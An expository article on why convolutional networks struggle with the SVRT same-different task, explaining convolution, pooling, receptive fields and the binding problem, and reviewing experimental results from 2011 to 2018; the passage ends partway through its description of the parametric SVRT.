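# Why convolutional networks struggle to judge same and different: the missing binding of image regions to objects

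## The same-different task and how a convolutional network reads an image

In the same-different task, a person or a computer program decides whether two items in one image are identical. Much of the research on it uses problem 1 of the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), a set of 23 yes-or-no problems that Fleuret, Li and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Comparing machines and humans on a visual categorization test*. Each image in problem 1 is a white square, 128 pixels on a side, on which a program draws two irregular closed curves in black at random places. The right answer is "same" if one curve is an exact copy of the other, moved but not turned or resized, and "different" otherwise.

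A convolutional neural network is a program that learns to classify images from labelled examples. In the 2010s, these networks came to rival people at sorting photographs into a thousand categories. Yet early networks could hardly learn problem 1, and later ones learned it mainly for drawings like those they had trained on. Researchers disagree about why, and their disagreement is largely about how these networks process an image.

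Fleuret and colleagues wanted a test in which knowing familiar objects would give no advantage, so they wrote a program that generates new shapes without colour, texture, shading or noise. Each problem has two categories of image, and the program can produce unlimited examples of each. No image belongs to both categories, so anyone who knows the rule can classify every image correctly. Human participants must work out the rule themselves. They see one image at a time, pick a category and learn whether they were right, while the earlier images stay on the screen, sorted by category. They pass if they give seven right answers in a row and fail if they see 35 images without doing so. A machine learns from a batch of labelled images and then classifies new ones.

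Some SVRT problems are spatial-relation tasks, in which the answer depends on how the items are arranged. In problem 4, the question is whether a small shape lies inside or outside a large one, and in problem 9, it is whether the largest of three shapes lies between the other two. The same-different tasks include harder variants of problem 1, such as problem 21, where a copy still counts as "same" after being rotated and resized.

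Problem 1 is unusual because no feature of the image is evidence for either answer. If the task were to decide whether a photograph shows a labrador, floppy ears and a broad muzzle would count in favour wherever they appeared. A sharp corner on one of the SVRT curves is not evidence by itself, because the answer depends on whether the other curve has the same corner in the corresponding place. Matthew Ricci, a machine-learning researcher at Brown University, told Quanta Magazine, in *Same or Different?*, that this is the simplest question about an image that has nothing to do with its features. Ricci, Cadène and Serre (2020) write in *Same-different conceptualization* that classification ties particular collections of features to labels, whereas a judgement of sameness should work whatever the features are.

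*Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* breaks the task into two steps. A network would have to describe each object individually, then base its decision on the relation between the two descriptions. This assumes that something has already separated the two objects.

### From pixels to an answer

A convolutional network takes in an image as a grid of numbers. Its basic operation is convolution, which slides a filter, a small grid of weights, across the image. At each position, the network multiplies each pixel under the filter by the corresponding weight and adds up the products. These sums form a new grid, called the filter's feature map. Fleuret's deep learning lecture *Convolutions* gives a one-dimensional example in which the filter (−1, 1) passes along the row 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 and produces 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The output is zero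 where the values stay level and one where they rise, so this filter is a simple edge detector.

The filter keeps the same weights at every position. A layer of twelve 4×4-pixel filters therefore has only 192 weights (not counting one constant per filter), however large the image is. Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutional Neural Networks* explains that this design makes each output depend only on nearby pixels, and that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. An edge detector that works in the top left corner therefore works everywhere else too.

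After each convolution the network usually sets negative values to zero and then applies pooling, which summarises small blocks of a feature map. The most common form, max-pooling, keeps the largest value in each block. In Fleuret's example in *Pooling*, the row 1, 4, −1, 0, 2, −2, 1, 3, 3, 1 becomes 4, 0, 2, 3, 3 when the blocks are two numbers long. Swapping the first 1 and the 4 would not change the output. This helps the network recognise a dog, since the exact position of an ear hardly matters. It is less clearly useful for comparing two outlines, because the features have to keep enough fine detail about each item to allow a later comparison, as Ricci and colleagues point out.

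The next layer applies filters to the feature maps of the layer below instead of to the pixels, so its units can respond to combinations, such as two edges that meet in a corner. Each unit also draws on a larger part of the image. The part of the image that can influence a unit is its receptive field, and *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives a formula for its width:

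$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the filter or pooling window in layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$, the number of positions the window moves at each step. A stride of two roughly halves the map's height and width and doubles the amount that each later layer adds to the receptive field.

In *Not-So-CLEVR*, Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) built nine convolutional networks for the SVRT. One of them has four convolutional layers, with 4×4 filters in the first and 2×2 filters in the others. Pooling with a 3×3 window and a stride of two follows each convolution. The table shows how an SVRT image passes through these layers if the network adds no border of blank pixels around its maps. The size of each map is then the number of places where the window fits.

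| Stage | Size of each map | Number of maps | Receptive field in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 128×128 | 1 | 1×1 |
| Convolution 1 | 125×125 | 12 | 4×4 |
| Pooling 1 | 62×62 | 12 | 6×6 |
| Convolution 2 | 61×61 | 24 | 8×8 |
| Pooling 2 | 30×30 | 24 | 12×12 |
| Convolution 3 | 29×29 | 48 | 16×16 |
| Pooling 3 | 14×14 | 48 | 24×24 |
| Convolution 4 | 13×13 | 96 | 32×32 |
| Pooling 4 | 6×6 | 96 | 48×48 |

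At the end there are 36 positions, with 96 numbers at each. Every position covers a window of 48×48 pixels, and neighbouring windows start 16 pixels apart, so they overlap heavily.

The image now contains two identical curves, each 30 pixels wide and 30 high. Counting pixels from zero, the left curve occupies columns 10 to 39 and its copy columns 60 to 89, both in rows 40 to 69. Filters in the first layer respond along the outlines, and each response indicates that a line runs in some direction at some spot. Matching pieces of the two curves produce the same responses at different positions. These responses don't indicate which curve a piece belongs to.

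In the last maps, one row of six positions has windows that cover the full height of the curves. The leftmost window (columns 0 to 47) contains the whole left curve and nothing else. The next contains most of the left curve and a sliver of the copy. The third contains the right edge of the left curve and two thirds of the copy. The fourth contains only the whole copy, and the last two contain parts of it. In the bottom row of the grid, all six windows contain only blank background. Because the windows lie on a fixed grid, what each one contains depends on where the shapes happen to fall. Kim and colleagues note that, in general, the features at one location in a deep layer may stand for background, part of an item or several items at once.

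The copy lies 50 pixels to the right of the original. Because 50 is not a multiple of 16, the left curve begins 10 pixels from the edge of its window, while the copy begins 12 pixels from the edge of its own. Convolution with a stride of one would give both curves the same responses, only shifted, but four rounds of pooling with a stride of two remove that guarantee. The 96 numbers for the left curve can therefore differ from the 96 for its copy, even though the curves are identical.

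The remaining layers are not arranged as a grid. The network joins all 3,456 numbers into one list and passes it to a fully connected layer, in which each of 1,024 units has its own weight for every number. That makes about 3.5 million weights, compared with 192 in the first convolutional layer. A weight for the top left position applies to that position in every image, whether or not a curve is there. Two more layers of 1,024 units follow, and then two outputs, one for "same" and one for "different". The larger output is the network's answer.

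All the weights start out random. Training runs labelled images through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. The label is a single word for the whole image and doesn't indicate where the curves are, or even that there are two of them.

So no stage of the process has to mark where one shape ends and the other begins. The architecture does not require it, and training rewards it only insofar as it helps the network get the label right. With millions of adjustable weights, the network might still learn to do something like this if that were the easiest way to reduce the error.

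### Familiar and unfamiliar drawings

A correct answer does not show how the network reached it. Fleuret and colleagues gave the two categories of each problem the same average number of black pixels so that counting them would not reveal the answer, but they still found other giveaways. In problem 8, for example, the small shape lies inside the large one in only one category, and the black pixels in that category are less spread out. A program could sort the images by this spread without detecting whether one shape is inside the other.

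Testing on new images guards against memorised answers, but what else it can show depends on where those images come from. In an in-distribution test, the same procedure generates the training and test images. For example, a network might be trained on problem 1 and then tested on new images from the program for problem 1. The curves are new, but the line width, typical size and drawing style stay the same, as do any accidental cues that give away the answer.

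An out-of-distribution test applies the same rule to images generated by a different procedure. Puebla and Bowers (2022), in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, made nine new sets of such images. In one set, each image shows two arrows, each a line with one or two triangular heads. The arrows in a "same" image are identical, and in a "different" image the heads of one point the opposite way. A network that has learned what "same" means from random curves should be able to judge arrows without further training. *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks* (2024) extends the approach to 13 new sets, all held back from training.

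*Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) argues that success on out-of-distribution images is much stronger evidence that a network has learned an abstract relation, because the network is less likely to be relying on accidental features of the training set. That seems right, though images can be more or less out of distribution. Puebla and Bowers note that some of their sets, such as the irregular polygons, look much more like the original curves than others do, so success on polygons is weaker evidence than success on arrows. Failure is harder to interpret than success, because a network might have partly learned the relation and still fail if its early filters respond poorly to an unfamiliar style of drawing.

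### The explanation and what would test it

The explanation under examination is that convolutional networks struggle to judge sameness because they have no mechanism for binding, which means representing, anew for each image, which features belong together as one object. According to this explanation, networks without binding never divide an image into separate parts that they could analyse one by one and then compare.

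Kim and colleagues proposed a version of this idea in 2018 as a partial explanation. Brown University's *Research identifies key weakness in modern computer vision systems* (2018) explains more plainly that the programs cannot tell where one object stops and another object, or the background, begins. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, by Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), makes a broader argument that covers language and planning as well as vision. They write that in ordinary networks, the architecture and the weights largely determine which information goes where, and training fixes both. The network then has little freedom to regroup information to suit a particular image.

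If the explanation is right, a network should do much better when the objects are already separated for it. It should also find sameness harder to judge than position in the same images, since otherwise the images themselves might be causing the difficulty. And a network with a built-in way of separating objects should cope better with unfamiliar drawings. None of these observations alone would prove the explanation. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, warn that a mechanism can be sufficient for a task without being necessary. Separating the objects might simply make the problem easier, even for a network that could have solved it without that help.

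The strongest evidence against the binding explanation would be an ordinary convolutional network that judged sameness correctly across many unfamiliar styles of drawing. Interpreting that result would still require examining the network's internal responses. If they kept the two objects separate, training would have produced a kind of binding, and it would be wrong to suppose that the architecture rules binding out. If they did not, the task would not require binding. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) describes it as having been an open question whether the early failures came from a lack of the right inductive biases, which are built-in preferences for some solutions over others. The alternative is that the networks had the wrong training.

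A network's failure to learn a task also needs careful interpretation. Funke and colleagues point out that small changes to a network or its training can make a task much easier to learn, so difficulty in learning need not mean that a mechanism is missing. Adam Santoro, a researcher at DeepMind, told Quanta Magazine that neural networks have been mathematically shown to be able, in principle, to approximate any function. Suitable weights for problem 1 should therefore exist, at least for a large enough network. An explanation of why networks struggle with the problem has to address what training finds in practice, and one network's failure after one course of training is weak evidence for such an explanation.

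## What it means to bind image regions to objects

Greff and colleagues took the term "binding problem" from neuroscience, where it refers to the question, not yet fully answered, of how a brain keeps the properties of one object together when it handles colour, shape and movement in different places. They use the term for an ability that artificial networks lack, which they divide into segregation, representation and composition. Segregation splits the raw input into objects. In Problem 1 of the SVRT, it would assign every piece of black line to one of the two curves. Representation keeps the information about each object together and apart from the rest, which would give one description per curve. Composition relates objects to each other, and here it would compare the two descriptions.

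The descriptions also have to share a format, so that the number at a given position in each stands for the same property. A network could keep the curves apart by giving one group of units the left half of the image and another group the right half. But the seventeenth unit on the left might then respond to sharp corners and the seventeenth on the right to gentle bends, so subtracting one list from the other would be meaningless. Greff and colleagues raise this point about plain fully connected networks, which can avoid mixing objects up by learning separate features for each, but this makes the objects hard to compare. The SVRT network described above uses the same filters at every position, so its feature maps have a common format, apart from the differences that pooling introduces, but its fully connected layers are not guaranteed to have one.

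Composition often also requires role binding, which links an already separate object to its place in a relation. "Mary hit John" and "John hit Mary" involve the same people and the same action, but the roles differ. Greff and colleagues call this variable binding, by analogy with giving values to the variables in a formula. Roles matter in problem 4 of the SVRT, because a small shape inside a large one is not the same as a large shape inside a small one. They matter much less in problem 1, because whether two curves are the same doesn't depend on which comes first in the comparison. A network that fails problem 1 is therefore more likely to have trouble with segregation or representation than with roles.

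Shadlen and Movshon (1999) argue that the binding problem is a series of related problems, and they ask whether it is uniquely difficult. They are writing about the brain, but it is also important to keep these problems separate when studying convolutional networks. A network could separate two curves perfectly and still have no way of comparing them, so failure at the same-different task does not by itself indicate a failure to segregate the curves.

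### Fixed weights and changing images

Greff and colleagues blame fixed routing, and a fully connected layer shows what that means. Each unit in it computes

$$y_j = \max\Big(0,\; b_j + \sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i\Big)$$

where the $x_i$ are the numbers from the layer below, $w_{ji}$ is the weight that unit $j$ gives to the number $x_i$, and $b_j$ is a constant. The $x_i$ change with every image. Once training is over, the weights do not.

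In the earlier example, the left curve filled the first of six windows in its row and the copy filled the fourth. Suppose that training has produced units that compare the numbers from those two positions. If both curves then move 32 pixels to the right, which is two window steps, they fill the third and sixth windows. The units still read the first and fourth windows, but the first now contains a sliver of the left curve, and the fourth contains most of the left curve plus a sliver of the copy. The units' weights are the same as before, but they no longer compare anything useful.

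The last maps of that network have 36 positions, which make 630 pairs. In the simplest scheme, the network would need suitable weights for every pair of positions where the curves might fall, and would have to learn them from images with curves at those positions. A network with binding would pick out the positions that hold the curves in a given image and send both to the same comparison. One candidate mechanism is attention, in which a network computes some of its weights from the input.

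Even with fixed weights, the connections that carry a signal change from one image to the next, because max-pooling and the zeroing of negative values block some signals and pass others depending on the image. Greff and colleagues allow for this with the word "largely". Their argument gives good reason to expect that regrouping will be hard to learn, but it does not prove that an ordinary network can't learn it.

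### The superposition problem

Greff and colleagues use apples and pears, each either red or green, to show what goes wrong when a network represents several objects in the same units. Each colour and each fruit has one unit, which is 1 if the property is present and 0 if it is not. The simplest way to represent two objects together is to add their codes.

| Scene | Red | Green | Apple | Pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
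| Red apple | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Green pear | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red apple and green pear | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Green apple | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red pear | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Green apple and red pear | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two scenes with two fruits have the same code. No later layer can tell them apart, because it receives the same four numbers in both cases and so must give the same output, whatever its weights.

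In *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function*, the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg calls this the superposition catastrophe and illustrates it with an example from Frank Rosenblatt's 1961 work. In a system of four neurons, one responds to a triangle anywhere, one to a square anywhere, one to any object in the upper half of the visual field and one to any object in the lower half. An output neuron meant to detect a square in the upper half fires when the "square" and "upper" neurons are both active. A triangle in the upper half and a square in the lower half activate all four neurons, so the output neuron fires even though the square is in the wrong half. People make similar mistakes when they have too little time to look.

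Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, turn the idea into a quantity. Their feature code lists which features are present in a scene, and their object code $O$ lists which objects are present. The binding information in a network's internal representation $Z$ is the amount by which $Z$ reduces the uncertainty about the object code:

$$I(O;Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z)$$

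Here $H(O)$ is the uncertainty about the objects, in bits, before observing $Z$, and $H(O \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the two fruit scenes above are the only possibilities and are equally likely, $H(O)$ is one bit. The summed code does not distinguish the two scenes, so $H(O \mid Z)$ is also one bit and the binding information is 1 − 1 = 0, even though the code records every colour and fruit correctly.

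In the fruit example, a network could still tell same from different using the summed code, without binding any colour to any fruit. Two red apples give the code 2, 0, 2, 0. Any two identical fruits produce only zeros and twos, while any two different fruits produce at least two ones.

Outlines are harder, because one shape can have several features of the same kind. Suppose a code counts only corners and notches. In one image, each curve has one corner and one notch. In another, one curve has two corners and the other has two notches. Both images contain two corners and two notches in total, but the right answer is "same" for the first and "different" for the second. To tell the images apart, a network needs to record which features go together or where they are.

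### Recognition, location, segmentation and attention

A network can have any of several more familiar abilities that resemble binding, most obviously recognition, without being able to bind. It can detect an apple, a pear, something red and something green in a photograph without having any information about which fruit is red. It need not even respond to whole objects. Greff and colleagues cite evidence that apparent object detectors in image classifiers often detect only a texture that tends to appear with the object.

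Locating an object usually means drawing a box around it. If the objects are far apart, the boxes largely separate them, since everything inside each box belongs to one object. But if two outlines cross, their boxes may be nearly identical, so that each contains most of the other shape.

Semantic segmentation labels each pixel with a category, such as "road" or "car". In problem 1, it would label every black pixel "curve", which doesn't help separate the curves. Instance segmentation gives different labels to different objects of the same category, which is much closer to what the task needs. Greff and colleagues still distinguish instance segmentation from segregation. Segmentation usually just splits up the input, whereas segregation must also produce a separate description of each object for later stages to use, and the right split can depend on the task.

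Attention gives some parts of an image more weight than others. Early computer vision systems often did this by passing everything inside a window to the next stage, whether it belonged to one object or several. Attention can still bind features, however. According to feature integration theory, a psychological account of human vision, a "spotlight" of attention joins the features at one place into an object. But binding may not always need attention, since Greff and colleagues point to evidence that people register colour and orientation jointly even outside its focus.

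### A hole, a river, a ring of dots and two crossed outlines

All this assumes that it is clear what an object is, but Greff and colleagues acknowledge that no general definition exists. They give trees, holes and rivers as things that people find obvious but that are hard to define formally. For practical purposes, they treat an object as a coherent part of the input that is useful as a unit in many settings. They place its edges where one part of the input no longer helps to predict another. If a tree hides part of a balloon, an observer can guess the missing part from the rest, but if trees hide the whole balloon, nothing in the surrounding forest reveals it.

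A hole is a difficult case because it has no material of its own. In a line drawing of a ring, the pixels inside the hole are the same white as the background, so a program that grouped pixels by colour would group the hole with the background. Yet people count holes and compare their shapes. In problem 1, the object could similarly be either the black curve or the white region it encloses. Either choice gives the right answer, because identical curves enclose identical regions.

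It is hard to say where a river stops. One stretch of bank helps to predict the next but is little help in predicting the fields beyond, so prediction separates the river from the land fairly well. It works less well at the mouth, where the river gradually becomes sea. Whether a tributary counts as part of the river depends on why someone is asking. Greff and colleagues accept that what counts as an object can depend on purpose in this way. They give the example of a stack of chairs, which is one object to someone moving it to another room and several to someone counting seats.

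Twenty dots in a ring can likewise be twenty objects or one. The dots don't touch, so a rule that defines objects as connected regions would miss the ring. Gestalt psychologists found that people tend to group elements that are close together or alike, and both tendencies favour seeing the dots as one ring. Another grouping cue is the continuity of a contour. Vision transformers, a newer type of network, cut an image into patches and use attention to exchange information between them. *I Walk the Line* (2026) found components in several vision transformers that track continuous contours across patch borders. A network that relied only on unbroken contours would easily group the curves of problem 1 but might fail on the same shapes drawn in dots.

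Two crossed outlines are the hardest of these cases for any method based on location, because the pixels at a crossing belong to both shapes and no division of the image into separate regions is correct. Four pieces of line meet at each crossing, and the network has to determine which pieces continue each other. If the shapes are solid and one partly covers the other, some of the evidence is missing. According to Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021), object representations in the brain can fill in such gaps using prior information.

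A definition that covers every object would have to be vague, but a narrower one is enough for the same-different task. A network binds the curves if its responses show which pieces of line belong to the same curve and if later layers can use each curve's features together, separately from the other's. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) tests whether a network's responses show that two image patches belong to the same object, while Huang and colleagues test whether they show which features go together. A network might do well on one measure and badly on the other.

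### Can position and combination units do the job?

The fruit code is ambiguous partly because it omits position, which a convolutional network keeps. If the apple is on the left and the pear on the right, the feature maps contain "red" and "apple" at one position and "green" and "pear" at another. Greff and colleagues call the positions in a feature map "spatial slots", each of which can hold a description of one object. These slots work best when objects are well separated and about the size of the receptive field.

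An experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests how much position can help. They showed a vision transformer images of 18 coloured shapes, placed at random without overlap and drawn from 8 colours and 8 shapes. They then trained small networks, called probes, to use its internal responses to identify which of the 64 possible colour-shape combinations were present. The uncertainty about the objects was 39.9 bits. The best probe recovered 19.4 bits, or 48.5 per cent, from a single list of numbers summarising the whole image. A probe recovered 92.2 per cent from the full grid of responses, which keeps a separate list for each patch. The experiment used a transformer rather than a convolutional network, and separate shapes are the easy case for position. Huang and colleagues also caution that the network may not use the information a probe finds. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that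 a network must lose track of which features go together just because the image contains many objects.

Huang and colleagues define objects by their features and treat location as a feature, since it may be all that distinguishes one object from another. This is the case in a "same" image, where the shapes are identical. If a network separated objects by category alone, with one slot for each kind of shape, two identical curves would need the same slot.

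Another solution is to use units that respond to combinations of features. With one unit each for "red apple", "red pear", "green apple" and "green pear", the two fruit scenes become 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 1, 0, so they are no longer ambiguous. Riesenhuber and Poggio (1999), in *Are Cortical Models Really Bound by the “Binding Problem”?*, used this idea to question whether models of the visual cortex need a special binding mechanism. Their model resembles a convolutional network, with some layers that detect combinations of simpler features and others that keep only the strongest response across a range of positions. The top of the model retains how strongly each feature is present in the image, but not its location.

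According to the superposition argument, a second object should seriously confuse such a model. Riesenhuber and Poggio tested this with pictures of bent paperclips. Each top-level unit responded best to one particular clip. A unit passed if it responded more strongly to a picture of its clip beside another clip than to a picture of the other clip alone. A version of the model with only ten intermediate features succeeded in 40 per cent of cases. In a second version, each intermediate feature combined a two-by-two square of neighbouring edge detectors. With four possible edge directions at each position, this gave 4⁴ = 256 features. When each top-level unit used the 40 features that its own clip excited most, the success rate rose to 90 per cent. The features overlap so much that it is very hard to rearrange the parts of a picture without changing some of them, so the list of features still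 identifies the object without recording positions.

The usual reply, made by von der Malsburg, is that every neuron does respond to some combination, but the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of neurons. Eight colours and eight shapes need 64 combination units. Adding eight sizes and eight textures raises the total to 4,096. Even a crude description of a random outline as 20 short segments, each with eight possible directions, allows 8²⁰ sequences, or about a billion billion. Only a small share of these form closed curves that do not cross themselves, but there are still far too many of these curves for a network to have a unit for each.

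Another objection to combination units is that a network has to learn them from many examples, and von der Malsburg argues that they then suit only the context in which it learned them. Each new scene needs a new grouping, and a network cannot develop new combination units on the spot. *The What and Why of Binding* (von der Malsburg, 1999) concludes that ordinary neural networks need an additional general mechanism to explain what brains do. His preferred candidate is timing, with neurons that represent the same object firing together.

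This reply is strongest against units that stand for whole objects, but Riesenhuber and Poggio's 256 features stand for much smaller pieces. In *Neural Mechanisms of Binding in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, Cer and O'Reilly similarly propose that part of the cortex slowly learns units for combinations of just a few features. Many objects share these combinations, so the units can also represent new objects. Objects with ten properties, each with five possible values, come in 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 varieties, but 1,125 units are enough to cover every pair of values from different properties.

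The full set of pair units is enough for scenes with two fruits, but it can fail when there are more. Suppose one scene contains a small red apple, a large red pear, a large green apple and a small green pear, and a second scene contains the same fruits with small and large swapped. In both scenes, each colour occurs once with each fruit and once with each size, and each fruit occurs once with each size. Every pair unit therefore responds identically to the two scenes, although they have no object in common. Whether pair units are enough thus depends on the number of objects as well as the number of properties.

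The evidence from recognition supports this objection less strongly for the same-different task, because the combination units have a different job there. In the paperclip test, each top-level unit already had a preferred clip, and the test was whether the model could still recognise that clip beside another. In problem 1, both curves are new, so no unit stands for either of them, and naming them would not help anyway. The network has to determine whether the combinations present in one place match those in another. Combination units can make the description of each curve richer, which makes two different images less likely to produce the same code, but they don't by themselves bring the two descriptions together for comparison.

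### How strong a claim?

The claim that convolutional networks lack binding can mean at least three things, which require different amounts of evidence. The weakest is that these networks have no built-in component for grouping features into objects. Inspecting the layers of a standard network is enough to confirm this. But it does little to explain why the networks struggle to judge same and different, since training can produce abilities that aren't built in. The same networks learn to detect dogs, for example, without a built-in component for doing so.

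A stronger claim is that ordinary training, in which a network receives images and one label for each, does not lead the network to develop binding. Greff and colleagues defend a broad version of this claim, that neither larger networks nor more data are likely to produce object representations without suitable built-in biases. They conceded in 2020 that large language models were generalising well enough to suggest otherwise, but remained pessimistic about networks that learn from raw sensory input. Since then, according to *I Walk the Line*, researchers have found widespread evidence of binding in transformers. This weakens the general argument but does not show whether convolutional networks learn binding. The claim about training always depends on which networks and images researchers have tested.

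The strongest claim is that a convolutional network can't learn binding under any training, which a single counterexample would refute. This claim is hard to defend for images of a fixed size, because a large enough network can approximate a function that assigns each piece of line to a curve. Greff and colleagues themselves report that networks trained on images with every object marked can produce good instance segmentations. Many of those systems aren't clean counterexamples, because they combine a convolutional network with extra components that propose regions and process them separately. Still, they make it hard to argue that convolution itself prevents binding.

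Of these claims, the one about training is the most useful for explaining why early networks failed problem 1.

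## The first evidence that sameness is harder to learn than position

The binding explanation assumes that sameness is unusually hard for convolutional networks to learn. Low scores on problem 1 aren't enough to show this, because sameness might be hard for every learning method, or the networks might struggle with any relation between two objects. In either case, there would be little reason to look for something missing from convolutional networks that affects sameness in particular. The early evidence comes from experiments between 2011 and 2018, mostly on networks that were small and shallow by later standards.

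### Results from 2011 to 2016

When Fleuret and colleagues introduced the SVRT, they tested two methods on it, neither of them a neural network. The better one was boosting, which adds up the votes of many simple rules, each based on one measurement of the image. With 10,000 training images and only counts of black pixels, boosting had an error rate of 43 per cent on problem 1. Adding measurements of edges cut this to 13 per cent, and adding Fourier and wavelet measurements, which describe an image as a sum of wave-like patterns, cut it to less than 2 per cent. A repeated shape leaves a regular trace in the Fourier measurements, so a program can detect the repetition without separating the two curves. Given suitable measurements, then, sameness was not hard for every method of the time.

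In *Knowledge Matters*, Gülçehre and Bengio (2013) tested convolutional networks on a related task. Each image contains three pentominoes, which are shapes built from five squares, and the network must judge whether all three have the same shape. The pentominoes may be rotated by multiples of 90 degrees or doubled in size, and each sits in the centre of its own block in a grid of 64. After training on 80,000 images, LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, got 49.8 per cent of new images wrong. A second convolutional network classified all its training images correctly but still got 44.6 per cent of new ones wrong, so it had mostly memorised the training set. But decision trees, support vector machines and ordinary fully connected networks did no better, and there was no spatial task for comparison. The result therefore shows that the task was hard for the standard methods of 2013, but not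 that it was especially hard for convolutional networks or that sameness is harder to learn than position.

Gülçehre and Bengio also tested a network they designed for the task. It applies the same small network to each of the 64 blocks, then passes all the outputs to a fully connected network that gives the answer. Trained on 80,000 images with only the final answer as a label, it got 12.4 per cent of new images wrong. When they also gave it hints during training by labelling the shape in each block, the error rate fell to 0.01 per cent. After just one pass through 40,000 images with hints, the network went on to reach zero errors without them. Weights that solve the task therefore exist for this architecture, and Gülçehre and Bengio concluded that the obstacle was finding them.

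Their experiments also suggest that separating the objects is only part of the difficulty, because comparing them can be hard to learn even after they have been separated and identified. Each block held at most one pentomino, so this network never had to work out which pixels belonged together. In another experiment, they replaced the image with a perfect code for the contents of each block. A network given one code per shape learned the task without error. They then used 80 codes, one for every combination of shape, rotation and size, and counted objects as the same only if their codes matched exactly. One network made no errors on its training examples but got 25.8 per cent of new ones wrong.

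*25 years of CNNs* (Stabinger, Rodríguez-Sánchez and Piater, 2016) tested LeNet and the much newer and larger GoogLeNet, which had already learned to classify photographs, on 20 of the 23 SVRT problems, with 40,000 training images per problem. Both networks scored between 87 and 100 per cent on the spatial problems, but between 50 and 59 per cent on most problems that require comparing shapes. The larger network did not help with shape comparison, as GoogLeNet scored exactly 50 per cent on problem 1.

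Three of the comparison problems did not fit the pattern. For example, LeNet scored 98 per cent on problem 16, where the task is to judge whether one group of three shapes mirrors another. Stabinger and colleagues found that the SVRT program generates these images with cues that let the networks classify them without comparing shapes.

### Nine networks on 23 problems

These studies had tried only a few architectures, so an unlucky choice of network might have explained their poor results. Kim and colleagues therefore tested nine networks, combining two, four or six convolutional layers with first-layer filters two, four or six pixels wide. They trained each network separately on each SVRT problem. For each problem they generated 2 million images, used half for training and half for testing, and reported the accuracy of the best network.

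The table compares their results with the earlier ones on seven problems, the first four involving sameness and the last three position. Kim and colleagues published their accuracies as a graph, and the table uses the values that Stabinger, Peer and colleagues (2021) read off it in *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts*. The boosting column uses all the measurements, including the Fourier ones. The next column gives the average number of images people saw before starting a run of seven right answers, excluding those who failed.

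| Problem | Question | LeNet (% right) | GoogLeNet (% right) | Best of the nine networks (% right) | Boosting (% right) | Images people needed | Failures among 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Are the two shapes identical? | 57 | 50 | 62 | 98 | 3.3 | 1 |
| 15 | Are the four shapes identical? | 52 | 50 | 68 | 100 | 3.2 | 2 |
| 20 | Is one shape the mirror image of the other? | 55 | 50 | 56 | 70 | 6.1 | 1 |
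| 21 | Are the shapes identical after turning and resizing? | 51 | 51 | 59 | 50 | 13.1 | 7 |
| 4 | Is the small shape inside the large one? | 98 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 2.6 | 0 |
| 9 | Is the largest shape between the others? | 93 | 100 | 89 | 68 | 5.5 | 3 |
| 14 | Are the three shapes in a line? | 90 | 100 | 97 | 73 | 4.8 | 1 |

Every sameness problem was harder for the networks than any spatial one. People and boosting show no such split. People needed fewer images for sameness problems 1 and 15 than for spatial problems 9 and 14, and boosting was far more accurate on the same two sameness problems than on the two spatial ones. People found problem 6 hardest, and 12 of the 20 failed it. Each of its images contains two pairs of identical shapes, and the task is to judge whether the shapes in one pair are as far apart as those in the other. So the difficulty of sameness seems particular to the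 networks, at least on these images.

The choice of network also mattered more for sameness. The best and worst of the nine networks differed by less than 10 per cent in accuracy on the spatial problems, whereas deeper networks did significantly better than shallower ones on the sameness problems. This rules out one badly chosen design as the cause of the low scores, but it leaves open whether still deeper networks would do better. Much deeper ones later scored above 90 per cent on every SVRT problem.

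The contrast between people and networks is largest on problem 20. In the "same" category, one shape is the reflection of the other across the perpendicular bisector of the line joining their centres. Nineteen of the 20 participants learned this rule, from an average of about six images. The best network was right only 56 per cent of the time after training on a million images. Boosting did better with a hundredth as many.

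Guessing does not explain the participants' success. Someone who guessed every answer would have about an 11 per cent chance of getting seven in a row right somewhere in 35 images, so perhaps two of the 20 would have passed by guessing. But the contrast between six images and a million is less direct than it looks. The count of six leaves out the seven images that people then classified correctly, with feedback each time. More importantly, the participants were students aged 18 to 21 who had been comparing shapes all their lives and only had to work out which comparison mattered, whereas the networks started from random weights. Fleuret and colleagues note that young children might not do as well.

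### The same images with two different questions

The SVRT can't show that the rule itself makes sameness hard, because each problem has its own images, and the number and size of the shapes differ between problems. A network might do badly on problem 1 because the images vary more than those in problem 4, in ways unrelated to sameness. This is hard to check because the procedure that draws the random curves gives no simple measure of how much the images vary.

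Another flaw probably makes the networks look better at judging sameness than they are. The SVRT program draws "different" shapes independently, so they rarely look even roughly alike. As Stabinger, Peer and colleagues point out, a network could do well by matching a few coarse features, such as the number of sharp corners, without comparing whole outlines. This possible shortcut makes the low scores on problem 1 more striking.

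Kim and colleagues designed the parametric SVRT, or PSVRT, to remove the difference in images by using exactly the same kind for the same-different and spatial-relation tasks. Its items are small square patterns of black and white pixels on a grey background. Each image has a correct label for each task. The same-different label records whether at least two items are identical. With two items, the spatial-relation label records whether the line joining their centres is closer to horizontal or to vertical. The program chooses both labels at random before it draws the image, so knowing one label doesn't help predict the other.

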